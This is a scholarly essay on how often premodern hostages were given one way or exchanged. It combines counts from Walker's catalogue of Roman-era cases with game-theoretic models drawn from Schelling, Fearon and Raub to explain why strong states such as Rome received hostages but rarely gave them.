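# Unilateral and reciprocal hostage giving in premodern diplomacy

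## What a premodern hostage was and how often hostages went one way

Rulers, cities and peoples gave hostages to secure agreements with each other when no common authority could enforce them. One party handed over people it valued, often the sons or other kin of its leading men, and the other kept them for as long as the agreement was in force. Rulers used the practice in China in the eighth century BC, across the Greek and Roman world, and in medieval Europe.

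In 189 BC the Aetolian League, a federation in central Greece that had just lost a war to Rome, agreed in a peace treaty to send the Romans hostages aged 12 to 40 for six years. The Romans sent none in return. In 58 BC two peoples of Gaul exchanged hostages because the Helvetii, who were migrating, needed to cross the land of the Sequani. The Helvetii gave hostages for their promise to do no damage on the way, and the Sequani gave hostages for their promise to let the Helvetii pass in peace. Both cases are in the catalogue of ancient hostage incidents in Cheryl Walker's *Hostages in Republican Rome*, a 1980 doctoral thesis that went online in 2005.

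A hostage, in this sense, is a person whom one party (the giver) hands over to another (the holder) under an agreement, and whose safety or freedom depends on the giver keeping a promise. Hostage giving is unilateral when only one side gives hostages, as the Aetolians did. When both sides give hostages to each other, as the Helvetii and the Sequani did, it is an exchange, and each side is both giver and holder.

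Some agreements fell between unilateral and reciprocal hostage giving. Walker found six in which a Greek state entrusted the hostages it received to a third state. In her chapter *Roman Conduct toward Foreign Hostages*, she attributes this to the near equality of the parties, since custody elsewhere kept either from dominating the other. The Romans seem never to have entrusted their hostages to a third state.

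### Given, not taken

Medieval hostages were "given, not taken", as Kosto (2012) puts it in *Hostages in the Middle Ages*, whereas today the word "hostage" suggests a kidnapping. *The Hostages of the Northmen* (Olsson 2019), a study of Scandinavia from the Viking Age onward, sets out the criteria that go with Kosto's definition. The main one is that the hostage is a third party. For example, a king promises his neighbour peace and sends his son to live at the neighbour's court as assurance. The son has promised nothing himself, but he is personally liable if his father breaks the peace.

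A hostage differs from a captive awaiting ransom, whose own release is the subject of the bargain. He also loses his physical freedom, unlike an ordinary guarantor, who stands surety for a debt but goes on living in his own house. Both sides have to acknowledge the arrangement, so someone carried off by a raiding party is not a hostage in this sense, because there are no agreed terms for him to secure.

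Latin authors seem to have drawn much the same line. Walker's opening chapter, *Meaning and Purpose of Hostageship in the Greco-Roman World*, shows that Greek writers used *homeros* even for people seized by force, while Roman writers kept *obses* for people handed over by agreement and used phrases like "in place of hostages" for the rest. Roman writers also called a hostage a *pignus*, a pledge in the law of debt, which the giver got back if he kept his promise and lost for good if he defaulted.

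Historians have disagreed about how much of a treaty the hostages secured. Eugen Täubler, and others after him, tied them to the money clauses, as security for the war indemnity. Walker examined the passages in which an ancient author gives a reason for taking hostages and found some that fit this view, such as the one about the hostages the Samians gave Athens to secure an indemnity. More of the passages say the hostages were taken to secure a whole set of conditions or to prevent further fighting. A giver could therefore put its hostages at risk by raising an army as well as by missing a payment.

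Hostages and prisoners were harder to tell apart in practice than a definition suggests. Bennett and Weikert (2016), in *The State of Play*, warn that a medieval hostage's status could change during the stay, and that too narrow a definition excludes people who served the same purpose under another name. One example is Harold, the English earl who had to swear support for Duke William's claim to the English throne while in Normandy in 1064. They regard him as effectively a hostage, whatever his legal status. Their objection is fair for social history, but the narrow definition is more useful for counting how often hostages went one way. Seizures by force nearly always run in one direction, so including them would predetermine the result.

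### Treaty hostages and truce hostages

The count also depends on the length and purpose of the stay. Treaty hostages served for years to secure a lasting settlement, while truce hostages served for hours, days or weeks to secure a meeting, a ceasefire or safe passage. Walker observes that ancient hostages who guaranteed a conference between generals apparently went free once it ended in good faith.

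Treaty and truce hostages were given in different circumstances. A treaty often came at the end of a war, when the losing side could not demand hostages of its own. A truce came while both armies were still in the field and had reason to fear an ambush, so hostages on both sides were more natural, though not automatic. In Walker's ancient cases, the weaker general usually asked for a conference, and the stronger one demanded a hostage in return. Olsson, following Kosto, associates medieval ceasefires with hostages from both sides. A claim that exchanges were common or rare is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies whether it covers treaties, truces or both.

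### Counting the cases

Walker concludes that unilateral giving under a formal agreement between two nations makes up "by far the greatest number" of incidents. This can be checked against her appendix, *Historical and Legendary Hostages*, which lists 257 numbered incidents from the age of legend to the reign of Augustus, with the giver, the holder and, where she could decide, a type. In the figures below, each numbered incident is one case, even if it covers several ancient sources or successive deliveries. A case counts as an exchange or a treaty if at least one of its lines has that label, including three treaty cases that Walker marked with a question mark.

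| Type in Walker's appendix | Cases | Share of 257 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange | 8 | 3.1% |
| Formal one-way giving ("Treaty") | 146 | 56.8% |
| Private agreement or seizure by force only | 48 | 18.7% |
| No type assigned | 55 | 21.4% |

Among the formal agreements, one-way cases outnumber exchanges by about 18 to 1. The eight exchanges include the legendary pact between the Trojans and the native people of Italy, and one that never took place, because the Gauls planning a revolt in 52 BC decided not to send hostages to one another for fear that doing so would reveal their plans. Rome was not a party to any of the remaining six, and Walker found no surviving evidence of a historical exchange in which it took part as an equal.

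The treaty figure is also too high. It includes a Ligurian surrender of 197 BC in which the Roman commander asked for no hostages, and at least two conferences, in 172 and 83 BC, whose hostages were truce hostages on any ordinary reading. Corrections of this size leave the ratio roughly unchanged.

A larger worry is that the list is weighted towards Rome. Walker writes that she did not search systematically for evidence on the Carthaginians, the Gauls or other peoples outside the Greek and Roman world, and in 89 of the 146 treaty cases the holder is Rome, a Roman commander or, in one uncertain case, Roman Syria. Because Rome won most of its wars, its treaties add many one-way cases to the list, whatever its neighbours were doing among themselves. Without the treaties in which the Roman side gave or held hostages, 53 one-way cases remain against the same eight exchanges, or about 6.6 to one.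 Unilateral giving still predominates in the remaining treaties, but by a much smaller margin.

There are fewer figures for the Middle Ages. Kosto surveyed the years 500 to 1000, from Central Asia to the Celtic and Scandinavian borderlands, and counted 325 hostage incidents. Olsson, who reports the figure, does not divide it into one-way and exchanged hostages, so the total does not show how often hostages went one way.

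Olsson himself writes that bilateral forms, his term for exchanges, "appear to have been far more common" than unilateral ones, which at face value reverses Walker's finding. The sentence has no footnote, but the notes on either side cite Kosto's general discussion of the varieties of medieval hostage, so Olsson is not writing about Scandinavia in particular. The next sentences describe temporary ceasefires, after which the hostages went home, so he is most likely writing about truces. But he also explains one of Kosto's categories, the "true hostage", as one whom each side gives when the parties sign an agreement, which suggests a broader claim.

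He gives no count in either case. He is also particularly interested in occasions when a hostage gave the weaker side some influence, and he uses "exchange of hostages" loosely, even for dealings between victors and vanquished. His remark is useful as a specialist's impression of medieval truces, but it is weak evidence about treaties.

### What the chroniclers left out

All of these figures count only what somebody chose to write down. In her chapter *The Termination of Hostageship*, Walker found no explicit account of hostages going home as their original treaty had provided, although she takes that to have been the usual ending. The returns that ancient authors did describe were nearly all favours by which the holder hoped to gain something. Truce hostages disappear from the record even faster. She knows of one explicit report of a return after a conference, and it survives because it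 explained what happened next. Medieval records are no more complete. Bennett and Weikert point out that a single use of the word *obses* may be the only direct trace that a hostage left.

Losses of this kind probably hide more exchanges than surrenders. A surrender with hostages was worth recording because it proved a conquest. In 191 BC, Scipio Nasica cited the hostages he had taken from the Boii of northern Italy when he asked the Senate for a triumph, a Roman general's victory parade. Roman authors tended to learn of an exchange between two foreign peoples only when it looked dangerous to Rome.

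The *Gallic War*, a history of Caesar's conquest of Gaul told from his side, illustrates the point. It is a source for 41 of Walker's 257 cases and for four of her eight exchanges, so exchanges make up about 10 per cent of the cases in that work and 2 per cent of the rest. Caesar suspected Gallic alliances and so had reason to watch them closely. Where no hostile observer was writing, two neighbouring peoples could swap hostages, keep their agreement and leave no record of it.

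The true share of exchanges was very likely above 3 per cent, but nobody can tell from these texts how far above. Details of these exchanges are also scarce. In *The System of Hostage Regulations in Rome and the Greco-Roman World*, Walker's chapter on how states chose their hostages, only two of the 84 historical incidents in which she could establish the hostages' sex were exchanges. But when a treaty ended a war between a winner and a loser, there is little doubt that the loser gave hostages to the winner. Exchanges between equals that are missing from the texts would change the overall proportion, but they would not make those settlements any less one-sided.

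### Broken agreements and the fate of hostages

According to the summary of Kosto's *Hostages in the Middle Ages*, the threat to the hostage's life in principle gave the guarantee its force, but in medieval Europe givers often broke their word and holders rarely executed the hostages. For antiquity, Walker counts in her *Conclusion* 35 known revolts after 218 historical deliveries of hostages, or 16.1 per cent. The rate is about 27.1 per cent for Caesar's campaigns in Gaul, where the record is fuller, so the overall count probably misses many revolts. Some holders did carry out the threat. The Romans executed Volscian hostages early in the Republic, and Sertorius, a Roman commander in Spain in the 70s BC, had some of the boys at his school for Iberian nobles killed and sold others into slavery when their tribes deserted him. Killing hostages could also make the holder lose the obedience they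 were there to secure. In 212 BC the Romans put to death the hostages of Tarentum and Thurii, two Greek cities in southern Italy, after an attempted escape, and both cities deserted Rome.

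## What one-way and exchanged hostages do to the incentives to keep a promise

A hostage influences the giver only while he is alive and in the holder's custody, as Rome found with Tarentum and Thurii. The strength of that influence depends on how much the giver values him, how likely the holder is to act against him, and what else the giver would lose by breaking its word.

Handing over a hostage can also benefit the giver, because it makes his promise easier to believe. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling points out that the right to be sued lets a company borrow money and sign contracts, because it allows the company to make promises that others will believe. In his account, enforcement requires an authority able to punish and a way to detect cheating. A ruler who hands over his son gives the other party a means of punishing him,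 but the other party still has to notice the breach. Hostages therefore suit a promise not to raise an army better than a promise that the giver could break in secret.

### A small model

The model that follows is an illustration with invented numbers in arbitrary units. A party keeps its promise if

R + qH ≥ G

where G is what the party would gain by breaking the promise, R is the loss it expects from armed retaliation, H is what the hostage is worth to it, and q is the chance that the holder would act against the hostage after a breach. If a hostage is worth 10 to his father and there is an even chance that the holder would kill him, he adds 5 to the expected cost of a breach.

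In *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (2009), the sociologist Werner Raub describes a similar condition in a simple game. One player decides whether to trust a second, who can then honour or abuse that trust. Without a hostage, the first player foresees the abuse and refuses, which leaves both worse off than an honest deal would have. If the second player can post a hostage beforehand, the deal goes through as long as he values the hostage more than the extra he would gain by cheating. Raub assumes in this simple version that a cheat always loses his hostage, so q is 1. Between rulers, q was usually well below 1 because medieval holders rarely executed hostages.

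Suppose a weak side and a strong side have just fought a war, and each would gain 10 by breaking the peace at a good moment. The weak side expects heavy retaliation for doing so, while the strong side expects little.

| | Weak side | Strong side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from a breach (G) | 10 | 10 |
| Expected loss from retaliation (R) | 8 | 3 |
| Shortfall (G − R) | 2 | 7 |
| Hostage needed if q = 0.5 | 4 | 14 |

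The strong side's promise is less secure than the weak side's, because the weak side can do little to punish a breach. If hostages served only to make both promises reliable, the strong side would have had to give the more valuable ones, but in most of the recorded treaties it gave none.

### Why the strong side can refuse

The table leaves out what happens if the two sides make no agreement. Suppose the weak side would lose 20 from further war. If it makes peace without receiving a hostage from the strong side, it loses 5 in tribute and has a 30 per cent chance of losing another 15 because the strong side finds an occasion to attack anyway. Its expected loss is 5 + 0.3 × 15 = 9.5, less than half of what it would lose from war, so it accepts.

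This result hardly depends on the 30 per cent chance of attack. Even if the attack were certain, the weak side would lose 5 + 15 = 20 under peace, no more than in war. However little it trusts the strong side's word, it cannot credibly threaten to refuse peace, so the strong side has no need to offer security.

The strong side can also demand a hostage. If the weak side gives one worth 4 and assumes the worst, that he will never come home, its total loss rises to 13.5, still well below 20. On the same assumption, it would refuse to give a hostage worth more than 10.5. This limits what the strong side can demand, but in this example the limit is far above the 4 it needs.

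I doubt that the weak side could often buy a hostage with extra tribute. It should be willing to pay up to 4.5, the amount a fully reliable promise would save it, and a strong side short of money might agree. But a weak holder who killed a powerful king's son would bring on the war it had made peace to avoid. If that lowers q to 0.1, the strong side would have to hand over someone worth 70 before the pledge covered its shortfall of 7.

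One-way giving can also make sense when one side acts first, regardless of which side is stronger. Schelling analyses a game in which both players prefer cooperation to mutual cheating, but each does better still by cheating a partner who cooperates. If they act at the same time, both need a way to make a binding promise, but if they act in turn, only the second does, because the first has already done his part by the time the second could cheat. Surrenders often follow this order, with the victor calling off the siege at once and the loser paying over the following years. A hostage from the loser is then enough to support that part of the bargain.

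The order of moves secures only what the victor does once. If the victor also promises to leave the loser in peace, it could break that promise at any time while the treaty lasts.

### What equals gain from an exchange

Two equals have less to fear from failing to agree. Suppose each would lose 8 in a war. Under a peace without hostages, neither pays tribute, but each sees a 60 per cent chance that the other will break the peace, causing a loss of 15. The expected loss from peace is 0.6 × 15 = 9, so both prefer to fight. If exchanging hostages lowers the chance of a breach to 20 per cent, each side's expected loss from peace falls to 3 and both accept. If only one side gave a hostage, that side would still face a 60 per cent risk and would refuse.

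The assumed level of distrust matters much more for equals than it did for the weak side. Equals lose 8 from war and 15 from a breach, so they need hostages only if they put the chance of a breach above 8/15, or about 53 per cent. At 30 per cent they would sign without any. Equality alone therefore does not predict an exchange. An exchange is expected when two parties can both realistically refuse to sign without hostages and distrust each other enough to do so.

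Equals may also have most to fear from a surprise attack. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon compares this situation to two gunslingers without a sheriff. Each prefers peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Fearon shows that if the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war, no peaceful division of the disputed goods will last.

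For example, suppose that whoever attacks first has a 75 per cent chance of winning everything in dispute, and that each side loses the equivalent of 20 per cent of it by fighting. Attacking first is then worth 55 per cent on average (75 minus 20), so each side will attack unless peace gives it at least that much. No division can give both sides 55 per cent.

In Fearon's condition, we can treat a hostage as an extra cost of attacking for the side that gives it. If each side gives a hostage who raises its cost by 10 points, each will settle for 45 per cent, and an even division holds. If only one side gives a hostage, who raises its cost by 20 points, it will settle for 35 per cent while the other still insists on 55. Peace is still possible, but the giver can get at most 45 per cent. One-way giving can therefore keep the peace between equals, but on unequal terms, which gives a ruler who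 regards himself as an equal a good reason to insist on an exchange.

Schelling makes a more modest case for one-way pledges. He imagines the United States sending every five-year-old to kindergarten in the Soviet Union, with each new group arriving before the last leaves. He thinks this would rule out an American surprise attack, but is less sure that a matching programme would bind the Soviet government, or that the Soviets could persuade the Americans it did. A one-sided promise may still be better than none, since a party that no longer fears a surprise attack has less reason to launch one itself.

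### How an exchange can weaken both pledges

Exchanging hostages probably lowers q, the chance that a holder acts, which has been held fixed so far. Suppose two equals each expect to lose only 3 from retaliation, because each hopes to win quickly, and each gives a hostage worth 14. With q at 0.5, the expected loss from a breach is 3 + 7 = 10, just enough to match the gain.

But each king has now both given and received a hostage. If one breaks the treaty, the other can kill the hostage he holds only by putting his own son in danger, and the treaty-breaker knows it. Suppose this fear reduces q to 0.1. The hostage worth 14 then adds only 1.4 to the expected loss from a breach, bringing it to 4.4, which is far too little to secure the promise. A holder who has given no hostages does not have this fear, though it may have others, such as the loss of obedience that Rome suffered in 212 BC.

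More valuable hostages are a difficult remedy. At q = 0.1, each side would need to give someone worth 70. Raub shows that when a giver can lose a hostage through bad luck, without having cheated, there is a limit to how valuable a hostage he will post. If a boy sent abroad runs an additional one-in-ten risk of dying of fever, the giver's expected loss from that risk is 1.4 for a hostage worth 14 and 7 for one worth 70. Before counting this risk, each side gains only 5 from the exchange, since it would lose 8 in a war and 3 in a peace, so both would refuse to hand over the more valuable hostages.

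The fall to 0.1 is an assumption, and real holders had options between killing a hostage and doing nothing. They could keep him for years or treat him worse. A holder could impose these milder penalties with less fear for its own people, so some of the deterrent would survive. That fear would also disappear if the holder believed that the hostage it had given was already dead. An exchange deters least when both hostages are alive and both fathers still hope to see them again, as is normal in the first years of a treaty.

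Schelling describes nuclear deterrence as a modern exchange of hostages, since each side can destroy the other's population without taking anyone into custody. He adds that the balance has to be stable, so that neither side can destroy the other's power to strike back by attacking first. Exchanges of human hostages needed similar stability, because a king who could get his son out by rescue or escape before breaking the treaty would remove the other side's power to punish him while keeping his own hostage.

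### Judging what a hostage is worth

The holder also has to guess H, the hostage's value to the giver, and the giver has an incentive to exaggerate it. In Schelling's example, a king sends his daughter to an enemy's court but cannot dispel the enemy's suspicion that he dislikes her, so the pledge does not reassure the enemy even if the king loves her.

The opposite mistake is to overvalue a hostage as security. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman gives a 12th-century English example. King Stephen held John Marshal's son William as security for John's promise to surrender a castle. John broke the promise. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he could make more sons, but Stephen spared William anyway.

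Friedman treats this as a case in which the holder overestimated what the hostage was worth to the other side. In the model's terms, H may have been low, but q was also low, and John may have guessed that. His boast is not good evidence of what he felt, since a father who expects mercy can safely sound indifferent. Friedman's remark about Stephen supports this reading, since he suggests that John might have hesitated if Stephen had been known for carrying out threats after they had stopped serving any purpose.

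The holder can sometimes also learn about the giver's intentions from a hostage. In the fuller version of Raub's model, posting a hostage signals reliability only if it is a smaller sacrifice for a reliable giver than for an unreliable one. A ruler who plans to attack next spring has more reason to keep his heir at home than a ruler who wants peace. The holder learns little if the ruler was not free to refuse, since a defeated ruler hands over his sons whatever he intends.

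### Pledges the holder would rather keep

Rulers could also have secured promises with silver, which is easier to look after than a hostage, but the recipient then has a reason to break the deal and keep the silver. Friedman illustrates this with a contract for rice. A buyer agrees to take 100 bushels in a month at ten dollars each, and the seller worries that the buyer will back out if the price falls. If the buyer pays a deposit, the seller has a reason to keep it and sell the rice to someone else. If the buyer hands over his eldest son instead, the buyer still has a strong reason to honour the deal, and the seller gains nothing by keeping the son.

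In the model, if the weak side gives silver worth 4 instead of a son worth 4, the strong side can break the peace and keep the silver. The pledge that secures the weak side's promise therefore makes the strong side's promise less secure. The strong side's gain from a breach rises from 10 to 14, and its shortfall rises from 7 to 11.

In a 1985 book that Raub draws on, the economist Oliver Williamson distinguished a pledge's value to the giver from its value to the holder, and called the danger that the holder will seize it the "expropriation hazard". His earlier article, *Credible Commitments* (Williamson 1983), contrasts commitments, which he describes as reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship, with threats, which are one-sided attempts to gain an advantage. A hostage taken from a defeated enemy has features of both, because he secures a promise but also gives the holder a threat to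 use against the giver.

I think Friedman's contrast between a son and a deposit is too sharp. A king's son is useless to a rice merchant, but a rival king holding the boy could threaten him to obtain things the treaty didn't cover. A strong ruler had little to gain by giving a weaker neighbour that leverage, which is a further reason for him to refuse to send a hostage.

Pledges that the holder values can also be useful, because they offset part of the holder's loss if the promise fails. Raub and Keren (1993), in *Hostages as a Commitment Device*, tested predictions from a game-theoretic model of hostage posting in several experiments. They report that the results supported two accounts of how people behave. In one, players choose the move that will serve them best, expecting everyone to follow their own interest later. In the other, known as maximin, they choose the option whose worst outcome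 is least bad.

In a companion paper, *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting*, Keren and Raub (1993) tested in further experiments when hostages promote cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. In a later survey of the 1993 work with Keren and two subsequent studies, Raub reports that compensation for the holder had a strong effect on trust and cooperation.

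Maximin caution, which judges each choice by its worst outcome, would help explain that effect. In the example of the two equals, an exchange makes a breach less likely, but the worst outcome is still a loss of 15, compared with 8 for war, so a ruler who looked only at the worst case would still choose war. If the pledge he held were worth 7 to him, his worst loss would fall to 8 and he could accept. Silver could be worth that much to him, but a boy whose only use was to be killed would not reduce his loss.

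The experiments are reasonable evidence that people understand pledges and respond to them. They are much weaker evidence about q, because researchers cannot test in a laboratory whether people would kill a child who had lived in their house for three years.

### When the balance of power shifts

The figures so far describe a single moment, but treaty hostages served for years. Suppose the weak side gave a hostage worth 4 when its expected loss from retaliation was 8, and then recovered until that loss was only 3. With q still at 0.5, its total expected loss from a breach is now 3 + 2 = 5, against a gain of 10. The hostage no longer deters a breach, even though neither side has changed its view of the hostage or the treaty. The holder would now need a hostage worth 14, but its power to demand one is declining.

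Fearon's account of preventive war explains why a holder might not wait for that moment. In his model, two states divide something between them in every period, and one of them is about to become stronger. That state will then demand a larger share, and it cannot commit in advance not to do so. The declining state may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning. In Fearon's account, it fears a later attack less than the worse peace it would have to accept.

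His condition for a preventive war can be written as

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ (a number between 0 and 1) is the weight that both states give to the next period compared with the present one. Let the rising state's chances go from 40 to 70 per cent, with δ at 0.9, and let the goods in dispute be worth 1 per period, or 10 over all periods. If war costs the declining state 2, fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 to it. Giving way is worth at most 1.9, even if it keeps everything in the first period, because afterwards the rising state can demand 90 per cent. An even division for ever would be worth 5 to each, which both would prefer to war, but the rising state has no reason to respect it later.

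Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism underlies preventive wars, first-strike attacks and disputes over things that affect future power.

Fearon notes that the rising state can have an incentive to give away some of its new strength. He interprets the old diplomatic practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, as an example. Giving a hostage is another possible remedy. Under the even division, the rising state would later gain 40 per cent of the goods in each period by breaking its word, worth 4 in all, so a hostage with qH of at least 4 would deter it. The rising state should therefore give hostages to the declining one, even if it is still the weaker of the two.

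Concessions can make the problem worse if they strengthen the side that receives them. Fearon's example is Finland, which refused in 1939 to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns feared that Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. Hostages could have the same effect if they included the giver's commanders or only capable heir. The giver would then be easier to attack, and the holder would have more to gain by breaking its own promise.

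The remedy also depends on q staying the same while power shifts, and there is little reason to expect that. A holder can insist on receiving hostages while it is strong, but by the time the other side is tempted to break the treaty, the holder may be too weak to dare harm them, because doing so would risk a war it would now lose.

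## Rome and the peoples it defeated

For most of the last two centuries BC, Rome grew stronger relative to the peoples that gave it hostages, so it seldom became too weak to act against the hostages it held. Rome made peace with Carthage, its great rival in North Africa, in 201 BC, with the Aetolian League in 189 BC, and with Antiochus III, ruler of the Seleucid kingdom of Syria, in 188 BC. All three had lost a war to Rome, and all three gave hostages and received none. Walker compares the hostage clauses of these treaties, as ancient historians summarised them, in *The System of Hostage Regulations in Rome and the Greco-Roman World*.

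| | Carthage, 201 BC | Aetolian League, 189 BC | Antiochus III, 188 BC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 100 or 150 (sources differ) | 40 | 20 |
| Ages | 14 to 30 | 12 to 40 | 18 to 40 or 45 (sources differ) |
| Who chose | The Roman general | The Roman general, with some exemptions | No rule survives |
| Replacement | No clause survives | For any hostage who died | Every three years, except the king's son |
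| Length of service | No term survives | Six years | No term survives |
| Indemnity | 50 yearly payments | Six yearly payments | Last payment in 173 BC |

Antiochus ruled a far larger territory than the Aetolians but gave Rome half as many hostages. Walker attributes this to the form of government. One king's son could restrain a whole kingdom, whereas an oligarchy had many leading families and Rome needed hostages from each. The numbers were also higher where power lay with many small communities. Sardinia gave 230 hostages in 176 BC, and the Dalmatians, a group of independent tribes, gave 700 in the 30s BC. A democracy was almost impossible to control in this way, which Walker thinks may partly explain why Rome preferred its subjects to have kings or oligarchies.

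Because of the age limits, most hostages were sons who had no authority of their own yet, even if they were grown men. Walker argues that if Rome had taken the leaders themselves, new leaders would have replaced them, perhaps old rivals who did not mind putting the hostages in danger. Taking the sons left the fathers in office with a reason to obey.

Rome also chose the hostages or at least approved them, because a ruler who could choose for himself might send people he was glad to lose. For an armistice with Antiochus in 190 BC, the Roman commander asked for hostages by name. Under the Aetolian treaty, the Roman commander could not take the League's general, its cavalry commander, its public secretary or anyone who had already been a hostage in Rome. The League would have found it harder to carry out the treaty without those three officials.

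Replacing hostages mattered because they lose their value over time. Carthaginian hostages were still in Italy in 168 BC, when anyone from the original group would have been between 47 and 63 years old. By then some would have died or lost touch with their relatives, and some of their families would have lost influence. Walker therefore thinks Carthage must have sent replacements. Livy, the Roman historian, reports that Rome returned a hundred hostages in 199 BC and another hundred in 181 BC. These may have been exchanges of old hostages for new ones, though his sources for both are doubtful.

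In 168 BC the king of Numidia, Carthage's neighbour and Rome's ally, tried to influence which Carthaginians Rome held hostage. His son asked the Senate to replace one of the hostages with Hanno, whose father, Hamilcar, seems to have led the opposition to Numidia at Carthage. The senators thanked him but declined, saying it would be unfair to pick Carthaginian hostages to suit the Numidian king.

Rank could also override the written rules. The treaty of 188 BC exempted only one hostage from replacement, Antiochus III's second son, also called Antiochus. In 175 BC his brother Seleucus IV, by then king, sent his own son Demetrius to replace him. Demetrius was about ten, eight years below the treaty's minimum age.

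### What Rome promised about sending hostages home

The Carthaginian hostages had first secured an armistice. In *The Punic Wars 11*, the Greek historian Appian has the Roman general Scipio demand 150 children of his choosing, 1,000 talents of silver and food for his army while envoys go to Rome. Scipio promises to release the hostages once Rome has ratified the treaty. In Appian's account, the peace terms also required Carthage to withdraw its garrisons from cities beyond its new frontier and surrender the hostages it held from them, so Carthage both gave hostages and lost those it held under the same settlement.

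The promise to release the hostages on ratification is hard to reconcile with the presence of Carthaginian hostages in Italy 33 years later. Täubler suggested that a "not" had dropped out of Appian's text and that Scipio had promised to return the hostages if Rome did *not* ratify the peace. Aymard objected that it made no sense for a victor to offer such a generous clause. Walker agrees with Täubler, partly because other truces worked this way. In 197 BC Philip V of Macedon handed over hostages and 200 talents on the understanding that he would get both back if Rome rejected the peace. In 151 BC a Roman commander in Spain sent the Celtiberians' hostages home when the Senate refused the terms he had negotiated.

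She also thinks Aymard overestimates the strength of Scipio's position. Scipio feared that a successor would replace him before he could finish the war, Italy was exhausted, and Carthage still had strong walls and an armed population. If she is right, even the loser of a decisive battle could obtain some protection as long as the victor had reasons to avoid a siege. But the only protection Carthage obtained was the return of its own people, and Rome sent no one to Carthage to guarantee this.

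### The indemnity or the whole treaty

The Aetolian treaty is the best evidence for Täubler's view that hostages secured the war indemnity, because both the hostages' service and the payments ran for six years. Walker, who rejects this view as a general rule, concedes in *Meaning and Purpose of Hostageship in the Greco-Roman World* that the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Thijs, in *Hostages of Rome*, mentions another case that suggests hostages secured payment. Rome demanded hostages from the Illyrian king Pinnes when he fell behind with his payments, years after the original treaty.

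Aymard argued that Carthage's hostages guaranteed the whole treaty of 201 BC. Allen writes in *Hostages and Hostage-Taking in the Roman Empire* that no ancient source explicitly links these hostages to the indemnity. Most of the ancient statements Walker collected about the purpose of hostages also fit Aymard's view, since only three incidents concern money.

Rome's treatment of its hostages also supports Aymard. Sparta gave five hostages in 195 BC and owed payments until 187 BC, but Rome freed four of them soon after Spartan envoys raised the matter in 191 BC. Demetrius of Syria was still a hostage about ten years after his family had made its last payment. If hostages had secured only the money, Rome released most of the Spartans too early and had no reason to keep holding Demetrius.

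Aymard was probably right that a breach of any important treaty term put hostages at risk. The payment schedule could still determine how long a state had to supply them, as it apparently did for the Aetolians and perhaps for Carthage.

### Surrender and the general's triumph

Most of Rome's hostages came from peoples who had made a formal surrender, or *deditio*. According to Thijs, the defeated community legally ceased to exist and handed over its weapons and all its property, sacred and secular. It usually also admitted Roman garrisons and gave hostages. Rome restored most such communities afterwards, but in theory it could destroy them. A people that had surrendered could hardly ask for hostages in return, since it no longer had the legal standing to bargain.

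Hostages were such a regular part of surrender that Romans treated them as evidence of it. Scipio Nasica did so when he claimed his triumph over the Boii in 191 BC. In 197 BC, Quintus Minucius had asked for a triumph after accepting the surrender of some Ligurian villages without taking hostages. The tribunes, officials elected by the common people, objected that a surrender without pledges was fictitious. The Senate refused him, so he paid for his own triumph on the Alban Mount, outside the city. His colleague Gaius Cornelius received an official triumph, with Gallic nobles walking ahead of him.

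Generals gave hostages a prominent place in these parades. In 194 BC Flamininus, who had defeated Philip V, had Greek youths, about 25 by Allen's estimate, walk directly in front of his chariot. Among them was Philip's son Demetrius (not the Syrian prince of the same name), who was about 13.

Thijs thinks this public value helps explain why Rome kept taking hostages even though they often failed to prevent revolts and were rarely punished. Hostages showed that a war was over, which prevented the next commander from winning fame against the same enemy. Walker's *Conclusion* gives the simpler explanation that the practice lasted because it worked. She cites several peoples who tried to recover their hostages before rebelling. In Spain, for example, the Iberians rose against Carthage in 217 and 209 BC only after it had lost control of their hostages.

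The two explanations are compatible, and Thijs accepts that hostages could also restrain the giver. Walker's *Roman Conduct toward Foreign Hostages* describes how, in 189 BC, a Roman commander dealt with Same, a Greek island city that had gone back on its surrender, by displaying its hostages in front of its walls to make it surrender again. But Thijs adds a motive for one-way giving that is unrelated to making promises reliable, since a general who had given as many hostages as he received would have had a much weaker claim to be a conqueror.

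### Hostages in place of a garrison

For a defeated people, giving hostages could be milder than accepting a garrison. A garrison puts armed foreigners in the defeated city, while giving hostages lets the city govern itself, though a few families suffer heavily. Walker cites two cases in which hostages served as an alternative to a garrison. According to legend, the Etruscan king Porsenna withdrew his troops from a hill overlooking Rome in 508 BC in return for Roman hostages. The other case concerns the Jewish high priest Hyrcanus, whose brother was among the hostages.

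The stronger side still decided whether to accept hostages in place of deportation or a garrison. In 180 BC, a group of Ligurians whom Rome was about to deport offered hostages in return for staying in their homes, but Rome refused. Rome could also insist on both hostages and a garrison. In 208 BC, during the war with Hannibal, the Senate heard rumours that Arretium, an allied city in Etruria, was about to change sides. According to Livy, whom Thijs quotes, a Roman commander moved a legion into the city and demanded hostages from its council. When the councillors asked for two days to think, he told them to provide hostages at once or he would take all their children the next day. Rome ended up with 120 children as hostages and a garrison in the city.

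Arretium had not surrendered, and Thijs finds no treaty clause that obliged it to give hostages. He thinks hostages and garrisons often went together and that Rome could ask even friendly cities for either. In such cases the agreement was little more than a formality, since Arretium's councillors gave up their children while a legion was in the city.

### When Romans had to give hostages

Republican Rome is not recorded as exchanging hostages on equal terms, and Walker thinks this is because an exchange acknowledged political equality, which Rome rarely conceded. Some Gauls tried to force a trade after they had given hostages. In 218 BC, with Hannibal on his way to Italy, the Boii seized some Roman land commissioners and offered to swap them for their own hostages. Rome refused, and the Boii kept the commissioners until the end of the war. When the Veneti, on the Atlantic coast, tried the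 same with some of Caesar's officers in 56 BC, Caesar attacked them, killed their leading men and sold the rest into slavery. In *The Termination of Hostageship*, Walker concludes that Romans considered individuals, however distinguished, more expendable than Rome's reputation for sovereignty.

If she is right, Roman hostages would have been poor security even for a state strong enough to demand them, because Rome repeatedly showed that it would not sacrifice anything important to get its people back.

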